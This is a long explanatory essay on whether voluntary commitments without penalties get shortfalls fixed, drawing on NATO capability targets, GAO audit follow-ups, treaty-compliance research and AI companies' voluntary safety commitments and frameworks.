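# Do voluntary commitments without penalties lead to identified shortfalls being fixed?

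## What counts as a shortfall, a remedy and a penalty?

Governments and companies often admit publicly that they lack something they should have, and promise to fix it. A defence ministry may admit that it has too few air-defence units, or a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) that it does not yet test its models for some danger. A promise that no law required is a voluntary commitment, and an actor that breaks one usually faces no fine or exclusion. Such commitments appear throughout NATO and European Union defence planning, national defence reviews, arms control, nuclear security and, since 2023, dealings between AI companies and governments. Whether they lead to fixes depends a good deal on what counts as a gap and what counts as a fix.

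A shortfall, or gap, is a stated difference between what an actor has or does and what it should have or do, by a standard set by the actor itself or a reviewer it accepts. A country with few tanks has no shortfall until it or such a reviewer states how many it should have. In defence, the missing thing is usually a capability, which NATO defines as "the ability to create an effect" by combining doctrine, organisation, training, equipment, leadership, personnel and facilities. By that definition, a ministry that buys missile launchers but trains no crews still has a shortfall.

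AI companies use the word "capability" in almost the opposite way. A dangerous capability is something a model can do, such as helping an attacker break into computer networks, and the shortfall may be a missing safeguard against it. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Some frameworks contain a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if the company cannot keep its risks below a stated level.

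### From gap to fix

Fixing a shortfall involves four steps: someone identifies it, the actor commits to fixing it, the actor does the work, and someone checks. NATO's defence planning, which NATO (2025) describes as a four-year cycle, includes all four. The alliance's two strategic commands list the minimum forces it needs and divide the list among the members as capability targets, each one a force or item of equipment that a member agrees to provide. Defence ministers adopt the targets and commit to including them in their national plans. The members then buy, recruit and train, and NATO helps to set up joint projects. Even in this fairly elaborate system, the check begins with self-reporting. Every two years each member fills in a survey of its forces, plans and budgets, NATO staff write an assessment from it, and the other members examine the assessment.

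Many commitments lack one of the steps. Sixteen AI companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, but Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor what the companies did next. Other commitments are checked only some of the time. Canada's Auditor General explained, in remarks recorded by openparliament.ca, that a department draws up an action plan after each audit, and that the auditors return a few years later for some subjects but not others. When they return, they do not often find that the improvements have solved every problem.

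It matters who identifies a shortfall. The US Department of Defense found many of its own in 2014, when it ordered internal and independent reviews of its nuclear forces. *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2020), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, follows up the reviews' recommendations. An actor that reviews itself knows most about its weaknesses, but it can also choose which ones to admit and word them so that they are easy to close.

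Peer reviewers are harder to influence. NATO members set each country's targets, and later judge its progress, by "consensus minus one", which means the country under review cannot block a conclusion that all the others share. But each reviewer will also be reviewed in turn, which may soften the criticism.

Outsiders have no such reason for tact, but they see less. Wang and her co-authors, for example, split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and looked for public evidence on each indicator for each company. The researchers did the grading, but they used a standard the companies had signed. An outside critic who applies their own standard may be right about the danger, but has not shown that a company broke its commitment.

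### Penalty and pressure

A penalty is a sanction that an authority imposes for missing a commitment, such as a fine, exclusion from a programme or a loss of funds. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* now sets one for large developers of frontier AI models, the most advanced kind. A developer that fails to comply with its own safety framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. The commitments in the framework therefore carry a penalty, even though the company writes them itself.

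Criticism, embarrassment and lost reputation count as pressure. In 2026 the UK Defence Journal, a trade news site, reported a NATO official's frustration at "nations not being able to deliver the equipment that is needed". The official said the complaint was general and not aimed at any single country, which makes it a very mild form of pressure.

A legal duty to report on a shortfall is not a penalty for leaving it unfixed. For example, US law requires federal agencies to tell Congress in writing what they have done about GAO's recommendations (GAO 2009). An agency can meet this duty by replying that it does not intend to act, and GAO has a category for such replies. To classify an arrangement, it is enough to ask whether an authority can punish the shortfall itself or only a failure to report on it.

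### Remedied, declared closed, redefined

A shortfall is remedied when the missing capability or safeguard exists and someone other than the actor can confirm it. For example, GAO had recommended that the Defense Department keep better track of its repairs to the network that carries orders to US nuclear forces. In July 2018 the department issued guidance telling its branches to report milestones, measures of progress and risks, and GAO recorded the recommendation as implemented.

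One could object that issuing guidance does not in itself fix a problem, and auditors share this concern. *ISSAI 3000* (2024), the international standard for performance audits by state audit offices, tells auditors to look beyond the recommendation and determine whether the audited body has "remedied the underlying situation" after a reasonable time. GAO's test is a little looser, since it accepts an action that meets the intent of a recommendation but not its exact wording. Deciding whether a shortfall has been remedied therefore still takes judgement, but someone other than the actor makes that judgement.

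"Declared closed" means only that the actor says it has dealt with the matter. The 2014 nuclear reviews produced 247 sub-recommendations, and all but 91 had been closed by March 2020. For the recommendations on nuclear security forces, the troops who guard the weapons, GAO found that a key measure contained unreliable data and that the department could not tell whether its actions had addressed the underlying issues. Some of those actions may well have worked, but the number of closures doesn't show whether they did.

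A shortfall is redefined when someone lowers, postpones or drops the target, so that the gap disappears without being fixed. The Auditor General of Manitoba (2022) followed up 41 recommendations from audits published in 2017 and 2018. The audited bodies had implemented 21, were still working on 13 and were not going to implement four. The other three no longer applied because circumstances had changed. The last seven count as neither fixed nor unfinished, and they are not all signs of bad faith. For example, a recommendation about an aircraft's spare parts rightly lapses if the air force retires the aircraft.

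Official definitions can hide the difference altogether. The *Data Definitions* published by US inspectors general, the auditors who sit inside federal agencies, count a recommendation as implemented once management has completed "final action". If management concludes that no action is necessary, final action occurs as soon as it makes that decision, so, read literally, a recommendation can count as implemented even if the agency does nothing about it.

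"Declared closed" refers to what an actor says about a gap, while "remedied" and "redefined" refer to what happened to it. A gap that an actor declares closed may turn out to have been remedied or redefined, or may never be checked. An actor can also remedy a gap without saying so.

### The arithmetic of a closure rate

The closure rate is the share of identified shortfalls closed after a stated time, and it can be calculated in at least two ways. In an invented example, a group of actors promises to fix 100 shortfalls within five years. After five years, they declare 60 closed, and the other 40 are still open. A reviewer confirms that 45 of the 60 are fixed; for the remaining 15, the actors had lowered, postponed or dropped the target. The closure rate is therefore 60% counting all declared closures, or 45% counting only confirmed fixes.

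| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Declared closure rate | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% |
| Remedied rate | 45 ÷ 100 | 45% |
| Share of declared closures that were real fixes | 45 ÷ 60 | 75% |
| Remedied rate of similar actors who promised nothing | 30 ÷ 100 | 30% |
| Most that the commitment can account for | 45% − 30% | 15 points |

The last two rows concern whether the commitment caused the fixes. Actors fix gaps for many reasons, such as a new threat, a rising budget or a customer's demand, and they would have closed some gaps without any commitment. If similar actors with similar gaps made no commitment and fixed 30 in 100 over the same five years, then about 30 of the 45 fixes would probably have happened anyway, leaving 15 attributable to the commitment. Comparing the declared rate of 60% with the 30% would instead give a difference of 30 points, doubling the apparent effect.

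The 15 points are an upper limit on the commitment's effect because of the selection effect, in which actors tend to promise what they already meant to do. If the promising group had already funded ten of its extra fixes before signing, the commitment accounts for only five points. This limit assumes that those who promise are at least as inclined to act as those who do not. If promises came mainly from the actors in the worst trouble, the true effect could be larger than 15 points.

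Data on a comparison group are the hardest to get. NATO, for example, assigns targets to every member, so there is no ally without targets to compare with. Researchers have to use weaker methods, such as comparing a country before and after its promise, or comparing a gap it promised to fix with one it did not.

### What the count leaves out

An implementation rate means little unless we know how long agencies had to act. GAO found that by September 2009 the Defense Department had implemented 80% of the recommendations made to it in fiscal year 2001 and 5% of those made in fiscal year 2008, because the newer ones had had less time. The average over all eight years, 61%, combines recommendations that had had different amounts of time. GAO's *Recommendations* page gives a more useful kind of figure, that agencies implement about 75% of its recommendations over four years.

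Counting also treats easy and hard gaps alike. A missing form and a missing air-defence brigade each add one to the total, so an actor who wants a good score will start with the forms. In the invented example, the 45 fixes could all be paperwork and the 55 failures could include everything that mattered. FEDweek, a news service for US federal staff, reported GAO's finding that the Defense Department had implemented 41% of 1,122 recommendations from 2014 to 2017, but only 26% of the 68 that GAO had marked as high priority. Those 68 have little effect on the overall rate, which would have fallen only to about 39% if the department had implemented none of them. High priority is not quite the same as difficult, and 68 is a small number, so the contrast only suggests that harder gaps are fixed less often. Weighting each gap by its importance would help, but someone would have to choose the weights.

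Organizations can disagree about how many shortfalls there are. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a US watchdog group, found that the federal health department listed 454 recommendations from its inspector general as open, while the inspector general listed 486. The department said the recommendations missing from its list concerned particular states or grant recipients, but POGO found this explanation insufficient.

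Missing evidence is the most awkward problem, because more of it is missing in some areas than in others. Military shortfalls are often secret, since publishing them would help an enemy. *ISSAI 3000* calls for audit reports to be distributed widely but exempts classified information. ExchangeMonitor's *Pentagon Agrees to Improve Records on Recommendations for Nuke Enterprise Improvements* (2020) says that the public saw only an unclassified version of one GAO report on the Pentagon's nuclear reviews, released in March, months after the original was issued the previous autumn. Companies have similar reasons for silence. A developer that describes in detail how it guards its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) also tells a thief what to expect.

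Secrecy can make a commitment look less or more effective than it was. Suppose that 15 of the 45 fixes in the invented example are classified. An outsider who relies on public documents finds only 30, the same rate as among the actors who promised nothing, and concludes that the commitment achieved nothing. Now suppose instead that the promising group publishes everything, while the other group, which has no promise to account for, publishes evidence of only 10 of its 30 fixes. The outsider compares 45 with 10 and credits the commitment with 35 points, more than twice the true ceiling of 15. Secrecy can also inflate the declared rate if it hides failures that would contradict a confident public statement.

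A shortfall may have been fixed even if there is no public evidence of a fix. In Wang and colleagues' study, a score of 0 means that their search found no sufficient public documentation from the company. The company may have done the work and not published it, may lack the authority to disclose what it shared with a government, or may have posted the document several layers down on its website.

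How much an observer can infer from silence depends on how likely the actor was to publish a fix. Suppose the observer initially puts the chance of a fix at 50%. If the actor publishes nine in ten of its fixes, hearing nothing lowers that chance to about 9%, but if it publishes only one in ten, the chance is still about 47%. Of the eight White House commitments, only the sixth, on public reporting, obliged the companies to publish what they did. A company that published nothing under that commitment therefore came close to breaking it, while one that published nothing about the security of its model weights may just have been cautious.

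## Why would anyone fix a shortfall that nobody punishes?

The fullest answers to this question come from research on international treaties. Treaties resemble NATO's capability targets and AI companies' safety frameworks because states choose whether to sign them and seldom face a penalty for breaking them. The main difference is that treaties are legally binding, and some officials will keep a commitment simply because it is the law.

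### Failure without bad faith

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states generally tend to keep the treaties they sign. They admit that nobody can prove either this or the opposite view, that states break treaties whenever it suits them. Iraq, for example, respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and it is hard to say how to weigh the one against the other. They prefer their own assumption because it is more useful to someone trying to improve compliance. Someone who held the opposite view would turn to sanctions, which they consider costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

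They expect compliance for fairly mundane reasons. Governments have no time to reweigh the pros and cons of every obligation, so officials follow the rule they already have. The rule usually suits the government anyway, because many departments argued over it before the government signed. The people who negotiated the rule also often have to run it afterwards. In the first decade of GATT, the postwar trade agreement, many of the officials at its meetings had drafted the rules and would have found it embarrassing to break them. Officials also feel bound by the law, though this motive is weaker for a defence target or a company's pledge.

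If states mean to comply, unclear wording may be one reason they sometimes don't. A 1972 treaty on missile defences required the United States and the Soviet Union to put early-warning radars along the edge of their territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably still the edge. It then built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing across its own territory. For years it said this radar only tracked objects in space, but it eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

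No authority had fined the Soviet Union, which fits Chayes and Chayes's view. But the United States had tied progress on future arms agreements to the radar, and the risk of losing that progress probably helped to end the dispute, though clearer wording might have prevented it. Some observers also thought that American silence about the earlier radars had encouraged the Soviet Union to go further.

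Lack of capacity supports their case better. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to cut their use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer and to report that use each year. Four years later, only about half had reported in full. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without technical help, which a fine would not have provided.

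Chayes and Chayes's other explanation is that large changes take years, so a check made too early will count delays as failures, much as GAO's newest recommendations looked neglected beside its older ones. Some agreements also require little at first and more later. The 1985 ozone agreement contained no substantive obligations, the 1987 protocol required a 50% cut in the main chemicals by 2000, and by 1990 the members had agreed to phase those chemicals out completely by 2000.

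If these are the usual causes, the sensible remedies are technical and financial help, better ways of settling disputes, and openness about who has done what. Chayes and Chayes would also tolerate some failure, as police tolerate driving slightly over the speed limit. They distinguish compliance from success. Members of the international whaling convention fully complied with their catch quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

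### Easy promises

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call this view the "managerial" school because it treats a broken promise as a problem to manage rather than an offence to punish. They accept that states mostly comply without much enforcement, but doubt this is evidence that promises work well.

They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. She counts about the same number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has not considered that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

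Governments choose which treaties to join, and they seldom spend years negotiating a promise they expect to break. A fair comparison of treaties therefore needs a measure of how hard each one is to comply with. Downs and colleagues propose "depth of cooperation", which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Compliance with shallow treaties is weak evidence about whether states would comply with deep ones.

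In their mathematical model, two countries each have tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Each would gain by cheating while the other keeps its word, and this temptation grows faster than the benefits of the agreement as the cuts get deeper. With the model's invented figures, a threat to retaliate for two periods is enough to hold both countries to a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Whatever the figures, a punishment deters cheating only if the violator would lose at least as much from it as it would gain by cheating.

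Most of the real examples Downs and colleagues give are of shallow agreements. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building. Its successor let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50–70%, so both sides could comply while expanding their arsenals. Downs and colleagues also dispute one of the managerial school's favourite examples, the Montreal Protocol, because most of the cuts in the main ozone-damaging chemicals came before states ratified it.

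When a treaty did demand a lot, some states cheated on purpose. The Washington Naval Treaty of the early 1920s limited the size of warships. Japan later built a battleship, the *Yamato*, that was 95% heavier than it had announced, which vague wording or a lack of expertise can hardly explain.

Downs and colleagues admit that there are exceptions. START, the strategic arms reduction treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, cut the delivery vehicles it covered by about 30% and warheads by 40%, with no provision for enforcement. They reply that the Soviet Union then collapsed, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. This is reasonable, but it makes their theory hard to refute, because a defender can always say that a state that made deep cuts without penalties had come to want them anyway.

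Downs and colleagues also concede that, in their view, changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. Any count of closed gaps may therefore include some that closed because of these changes.

Penalties may be so rare because political leaders know that a domestic lobby will sometimes give them reason to break a trade promise. They therefore agree to penalties that are high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to accept when they need to break a promise. On this view, the absence of a penalty partly reflects what the signatories intended.

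### A test on currency restrictions

Both schools can explain a high compliance rate, so the rate doesn't show which is right. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) offers an unusually good comparison group because its members can choose whether and when to accept Article VIII of its founding treaty. A government that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports or interest. It cannot withdraw the promise, and the IMF gives no direct reward for making it. The IMF has formal powers against members that break the promise but has used them very sparingly.

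Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied IMF members from 1967 to 1997. She estimated that a member had about a 50% chance of accepting Article VIII within 31 years of joining. Of the members that accepted it, 38 always complied, but the Dominican Republic broke it by restricting payments in all 31 years.

In the same data, countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations (350 of 1,354), while the others did so in 76% (1,326 of 1,746). Economic conditions explain some of that difference, since a country with strong reserves has less reason to restrict payments. Simmons controlled for such conditions and still found that signatories were up to 27% less likely to impose restrictions. She concluded that the commitment itself changes what a government wants to do, because breaking it would damage the government's reputation.

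Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the data and found that the share of future signatories with restrictions began to fall about four years before they signed, dropping from 70% to 31%. In those four years, their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed. This is partly because the IMF usually urged members to remove their restrictions before signing.

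Controlling for economic conditions does not remove this problem, because some reasons for signing are unmeasured. For example, a finance minister who believes in open markets is more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments. Von Stein's method treats each country's tendency to sign as the sum of measured factors and an unmeasured part, μ, and its tendency to restrict payments as the sum of measured factors and another unmeasured part, ε. If μ and ε are unrelated, an ordinary regression correctly estimates the effect of signing. But if countries with a high μ tend to have a low ε, signatories will restrict less even if signing has no effect, and the regression will wrongly attribute the difference to signing.

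She therefore estimated one equation for signing and separate equations for restrictions among signatories and non-signatories, and allowed the unobserved factors affecting signing to be correlated with those affecting restrictions. On a scale from −1 to +1, the correlation was −0.53 for signatories, which was highly significant, and −0.34 for non-signatories, which could be due to chance. After she accounted for these factors, the commitment appeared to have "little constraining power" of its own.

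The timing could also mean that governments removed their restrictions because they were about to sign and wanted a clean record. In that case, the commitment deserves credit for changes that came before it. Von Stein gives several reasons to doubt this. For example, countries became somewhat more likely to restrict payments again after the year of signature, which is odd behaviour for a government trying to protect a new reputation. Countries that eventually signed also had fewer restrictions than those that never did, even decades before signing, which is difficult to explain as preparation.

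Her result is strong evidence of a selection effect, but it doesn't settle what commitments can do. The method infers the hidden factors from a statistical model, and a different model might give a different answer. The result also comes from a single treaty, whose administrator encouraged members to sign only when they were ready. A NATO member has no such choice about its capability targets, but it can argue for easier ones, which is the kind of selection that Downs and colleagues describe.

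### When reputation matters

Simmons's account of reputation remains useful even if signing has a small average effect, because it explains when breaking a promise should hurt a government. Article VIII sets one clear standard, and IMF staff regularly discuss it with the government. If the government violates it, investors and traders have something definite to complain about and can take their business elsewhere, which would cost the country money.

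Their disapproval depends on what other countries are doing. Among countries that had accepted Article VIII, a large increase in violations by neighbouring countries (two standard deviations) raised a country's predicted chance of imposing restrictions by 62 percentage points. Simmons argues that investors learn little about a government from a violation when all its neighbours are also violating, and cannot easily punish them all. Neighbours also tend to suffer the same economic shocks, which may explain part of the increase, although she controlled for several kinds of shock.

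A strong domestic tradition of the rule of law, measured in the same way, lowered the chance of restrictions by 45 percentage points. This fits the idea that governments with a good reputation try to protect it, but it also fits von Stein's view that some countries are simply more inclined to comply. A more capable bureaucracy raised the chance by 38 points, the opposite of what we would expect if governments imposed restrictions because they lacked capacity. But lack of capacity was never likely to explain much here, because refraining from restricting payments takes little expertise, unlike raising an armoured brigade.

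A shortfall can also only damage a reputation if someone finds out about it. Dai, who studies how treaty bodies gather information, notes that researchers often credit international institutions with providing the facts on which reputation and reciprocity depend. These institutions gather facts in very different ways. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, inspectors make both routine and special visits. An actor has much less reputation at stake when its shortfall is secret or too technical for its critics to judge.

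### A simple decision rule

A simple rule combines these motives. An actor fixes a gap when

B + R + pF > C

where B is the actor's own benefit from the fix, R is the loss of reputation it avoids by keeping its promise, p is the chance of a penalty and F is the penalty's size. C is the cost of the fix, including any ground the actor loses to rivals that do not make the same effort. B leaves out benefits to anyone else, so an air-defence unit that mainly protects a neighbour may be worth little to the country that has to pay for it.

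Suppose that B is 4 and R is 3, in any unit, and that there is no penalty. The actor fixes a shortfall that costs 2 to fix, because B + R is 7, but leaves one that costs 10. It would fix the second only if the expected penalty exceeded the remaining 3. The penalty itself would then have to exceed 10 if the chance of receiving it were 0.3, or 30 if the chance were 0.1.

The table also includes a gap costing 5 and one costing 12. The penalty is 12 and has a 0.3 chance of being imposed, so the expected penalty is 3.6.

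| Cost of the fix | No promise (4) | Promise, no penalty (7) | Promise and penalty (10.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fixes it | Fixes it | Fixes it |
| 5 | Leaves it | Fixes it | Fixes it |
| 10 | Leaves it | Leaves it | Fixes it |
| 12 | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |

A promise without a penalty changes the outcome only for gaps that cost between 4 and 7. The actor would have fixed the gap costing 2 anyway, but anyone counting kept promises will count that fix as a success. If actors promise only to fix gaps that cost less than 4, they will keep every promise without doing anything they wouldn't have done anyway. Downs and colleagues suspect this pattern.

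The managerial school's argument is mostly about C. If finding expertise accounts for 5 of the 10 and an ally provides it free, the cost falls to 5 and the actor fixes the gap without any threat. If 4 of the 10 comes from losing ground to rivals, a joint promise that everyone keeps would reduce the cost to 6, which is also low enough. But each rival might do better still by letting the others fix their gaps first, so a joint promise may need either a penalty or a good deal of trust.

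Chayes and Chayes would object to the rule on the grounds that ministries follow routines more than they calculate, and that negotiating a promise can raise B by changing what a government thinks is in its interest. The rule also assumes that the shortfall is already public, but the prospect of a penalty may discourage an actor from admitting it.

### Which gaps should get fixed?

If Chayes and Chayes are right, actors will fix gaps when the commitment is clear and they have the money, skills and time to keep it. The remaining gaps should be recent, technically difficult to fix, or the result of vague commitments, and help should close many of them. If a rich and competent actor failed to meet a clearly worded commitment for ten years, that would be evidence against their view, unless circumstances had changed a great deal.

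Downs and colleagues would expect actors to fix shortfalls that are easy or useful for them to fix, and to leave those that are burdensome. They would also expect actors to agree to easy targets from the start. Lowering or postponing a target that had become burdensome would fit their argument. Evidence that actors made burdensome fixes without facing penalties or having any other reason to make them would count against their view.

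Von Stein's result suggests checking when the work began. If promises mainly reveal existing intentions, actors will often have started the fix before they promised it, and similar actors who promised nothing will do about as well. Simmons's theory implies that outsiders can make a difference when they can see the gap, care about it and can show their displeasure. It also implies that commitments will tend to fail together, because each broken promise makes it easier for the next actor to break its own.

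All of these positions predict that actors will fix gaps they want to fix when doing so takes little money or effort, so a long list of such fixes cannot show which position is right. Whether actors fix gaps that take a lot of money or effort is better evidence, especially where the commitment is clearly worded, the actor has the means to do the work and no new threat has made the fix more attractive.

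## Have NATO members closed the capability gaps they agreed on?

NATO's capability targets are a fairly hard test of these arguments, because many of them are expensive and the alliance cannot fine members that miss them. Most members can afford to meet them. Over 25 years, members have bought a good part of what they promised, often late, but they have left some large gaps open, in at least one well-documented case even after funding began to arrive.

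### How a member gets its targets

NATO bases its list of minimum forces on a political decision about the number, size and kind of operations the alliance should be able to run. NATO planners divide the list into a package of targets for each member, with priorities and dates. They aim for "fair burden-sharing" and "reasonable challenge", so they should not ask a country for more than its wealth and forces allow. The targets describe what a member must be able to do. In an example from NATO (2025), a member must be able to provide a clear picture of events on the ground but chooses its own equipment.

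Under the "consensus minus one" rule, a member cannot veto its own package of targets alone, but it can block the package if one other ally also objects. Deni's 2020 study for the US Army War College, *Security Threats, American Pressure, and the Role of Key Personnel*, found that members sometimes agree to back each other's objections, mostly over expensive high-technology equipment. In their national defence plans, governments then weigh the agreed targets against everything else they want to buy.

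At the review every two years, the commands add to each member's assessment a statement of how its plans affect the missions of NATO's top commander in Europe. NATO's military authorities then list the main shortfalls across the alliance, and ministers endorse an overall report, normally in June of even-numbered years.

A member that has missed a target receives criticism and advice. Reviewers may find that it has no funded plan for something it agreed to provide, but NATO cannot compel it to produce one. One American officer told Deni that an ally could avoid taking on more if it endured two hours of rough questioning every two to four years. Deni proposes making some rewards, such as posts for a country's officers or hosting a summit, depend on performance. He admits that this would be hard in an alliance that decides by consensus, presumably because the members with most to lose would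 have to agree.

### Three missing battalions

In its public overview of the Netherlands from June 2024, NATO judged that Dutch forces were clearly improving but still had serious gaps, above all on land (NATO, 2024).

| What NATO had asked for | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Three infantry brigades at high readiness | Three combat battalions missing, with no plans to create them |
| More than 70 supporting capabilities, such as logistics, medical care and transport | Some progress expected, but at least seven years late |
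| 30 F-35 fighter aircraft, rising to 52 from 2028 | Too few aircraft planned to meet the readiness requirement |
| Two refuelling aircraft, rising to four in 2032 | First two covered by a shared fleet; no plans for the other two |
| Eight ships for clearing mines | No plans to buy more than six |
| Intelligence and surveillance by the air force | Short-term targets met three years early, and some later ones seven years early |
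| Training teams for foreign soldiers and police | Fully provided |

The reviewers traced many of the shortfalls to a lack of people. At the end of 2023 the Netherlands had 40,821 full-time military personnel, almost the same as two years earlier. It had stopped its net loss of personnel and hired more civilians than its authorised number, but civilians cannot replace soldiers who deploy. NATO called recruitment and retention a "long-standing weakness" in how the country delivered its targets. The shortage kept brigades, ships and squadrons below the required readiness and prevented some from deploying.

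This partly supports Chayes and Chayes, who expect failures to come from a lack of capacity. A government can buy fighter aircraft and drones from abroad, but it has to recruit and train several thousand soldiers itself. Lack of capacity is a weaker explanation for the missing plans. The Netherlands is wealthy and had accepted the brigades, two of which allied defence ministers named as a priority in 2021. Three years later it still had no plan for the battalions, and the reviewers attributed several of its other gaps to long-term underfunding, which is consistent with the argument of Downs and colleagues. However, a new government was forming when NATO wrote the overview, and officials expected a new defence plan to follow, so the decision on the battalions may only have been delayed.

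The Netherlands also expected to spend 2.05% of its GDP on defence in 2024, so it could meet NATO's spending guideline while still three battalions short of the forces it had promised. After years of low budgets, the first extra money often goes on spare parts, ammunition and overdue replacements, so capability normally lags behind spending. Even so, counting the countries that meet the guideline will make the alliance look better equipped than it is.

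### The lists of 1999 and 2002

NATO has twice tried to close gaps faster by adding a public list of improvements to its regular, mostly secret planning. The first attempt was the Defense Capabilities Initiative, which NATO leaders launched in April 1999, during the air war over Kosovo. American aircraft flew about 60% of the combat sorties in that war, which showed how little the Europeans could do. The initiative contained 59 action items in five areas: moving troops, supplying them, striking targets, protecting forces and communicating.

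A group of senior officials met every month to review progress on the list, and NATO built the items into its regular targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Defense Capabilities Initiative* (2001), written for the US Congress. One analyst thought the real aim was to publicize those targets so that it would be easier to press governments for money.

By December 2000 the members had met just over half of the requirements, according to a NATO official interviewed for *More Work Needed on Defense Capabilities Initiative* (Garamone, 2000). Five months later the departing US ambassador to NATO gave the alliance a "failing grade". *NATO's Prague Capabilities Commitment* (Congressional Research Service, 2008) records later complaints from defence officials that the list had too many vague requirements and that many countries had bought only the cheaper items. Both assessments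 could therefore have been right, since a country could have met half the requirements this way and still been unable to move a brigade.

The expensive items needed larger budgets, but European members' defence spending had fallen by 22% between 1992 and 1999. NATO officials told Garamone that 11 of the then 16 European members planned real increases in spending that year. In March 2001, however, NATO sources quoted in a British newspaper named only six members that planned increases over the next five years. Some governments reportedly believed they could meet the goals by reorganising their forces without spending more, but most analysts doubted this.

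At their Prague summit in 2002, NATO leaders tried again with a narrower list of eight areas. Each government had to promise specific equipment, which produced about 460 national commitments. This should have removed the vagueness that Chayes and Chayes blame for many failures. Shortly before a summit in late 2006, NATO forecast that members would fulfill over 70% of the commitments (more than 320) by the end of 2008 and most of the rest in 2009 or later.

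The organisation that ran the programme produced that figure, which is a forecast of the share of gaps that would be declared closed. Most of the assessments that could confirm it are classified. *Progress on the Prague Capabilities Commitment* (Shimkus, 2005), a US congressman's report to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, a body of legislators from member countries, found that neither NATO nor most defence ministries would say much about whether national plans had changed. A 2008 study from the US National Defense University called the results "mixed".

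Shimkus could track progress on transport because most of it involved public contracts. Nine countries wanted ten cargo ships available for NATO operations. By September 2005 they had guaranteed access to three, plus the spare capacity of four British ships. For heavy airlift, seven countries had ordered 180 new Airbus aircraft that were unlikely to enter service before 2010. In the meantime, a larger group arranged to charter six Antonov aircraft from Ukraine for €70 million a year. Chartered aircraft can move troops, so this arguably closed the airlift gap, but only for as long as the contract lasted and the owner was willing to fly.

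Cooperation also made some fixes cheaper. Canada joined a German programme to convert airliners into refuelling aircraft, which saved it an estimated three years and about 50 million Canadian dollars. A centre in Eindhoven that filled empty space on allied ships cost about €100,000 a year to run and, according to NATO sources, saved €3.5 million in one year. These savings are small beside European defence budgets of about €150 billion, but the examples show that governments closed gaps once the cost fell, without the threat of penalties.

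NATO never formally closed the Prague list. The declaration from its 2008 summit did not mention the commitments and referred instead to general guidance for the next 10 to 15 years. A report to the Parliamentary Assembly that April called operations in Afghanistan "the principal driver for capability requirements". Governments with troops in the field needed airlift regardless of what they had promised in Prague, so some of the commitments that NATO counted as fulfilled would probably have been fulfilled anyway.

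Logistics was on both lists, and it was among the worst Dutch shortfalls in 2024. NATO's logistics requirements had changed over those 25 years, so the gap had not simply stayed open. The earlier lists covered supplying a fairly small force far from home, while the Dutch targets covered moving large allied forces across the Netherlands to defend Europe. But a member that had skimped on logistics for one purpose had little to build on for the other.

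### Sixteen years for a shared project

NATO also buys some things itself, such as communications systems, with money that all members contribute. The sums amount to less than 0.3% of allied defence spending. These purchases are useful evidence because no single government can delay one by leaving it out of its own budget.

NATO is slow to deliver shared capabilities. *Improving the Governance Aspects of the Common Funded Capability Delivery Process* (2016) reports that NATO's own auditors found the full process for one package of these capabilities could take 16 years. The auditors blamed a "tangled web of committees and boards", many of which had to reach consensus at each step of a project. They also found that the military commands lacked the staff to define their requirements, and that projects involving new technology were especially likely to run late.

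The auditors' second main finding was that the packages generally did not originate in the defence planning process, which made it hard to trace a project to a shortfall the allies had agreed on. NATO could therefore finish a project, and record it as a success, without showing that it had closed one of the agreed gaps. The commands also did not carry out the reviews of approved packages that their own procedures required every two years, so NATO effectively had no way to reconsider a requirement after circumstances had changed.

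All the NATO bodies concerned accepted the auditors' recommendations, and the alliance had already set out to halve the delivery time. But results for 2015 and the first half of 2016 did not yet show the improvement members had expected. The resource board, which wrote the official response, attributed this to optimistic schedules, unstable requirements, too much reliance on one agency and the time reforms need to take effect. It also accepted that earlier reviews had tended to add bureaucracy. A fine would have done little to fix these problems, so the managerial school could reasonably cite this case as support.

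### From three members to all of them

At a summit in Wales in September 2014, months after Russia seized Crimea, the allies agreed to stop cutting their defence budgets and to move towards spending 2% of GDP on defence within a decade. By NATO's counts at the time, three members spent that much in 2014, eight in 2021 and 22 in 2024. The alliance grew from 28 members to 32 over the decade, so a little over two-thirds met the guideline on time.

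By 2025, every ally except Iceland, which has no armed forces, was spending at least 2% of GDP on defence, according to estimates in NATO's *The Secretary General's Annual Report 2025* (2026). A senior official was more cautious, telling the UK Defence Journal in 2026 that almost all allies were close to 2% or above it. On either account, this is probably the commitment that NATO members have come closest to keeping in recent years.

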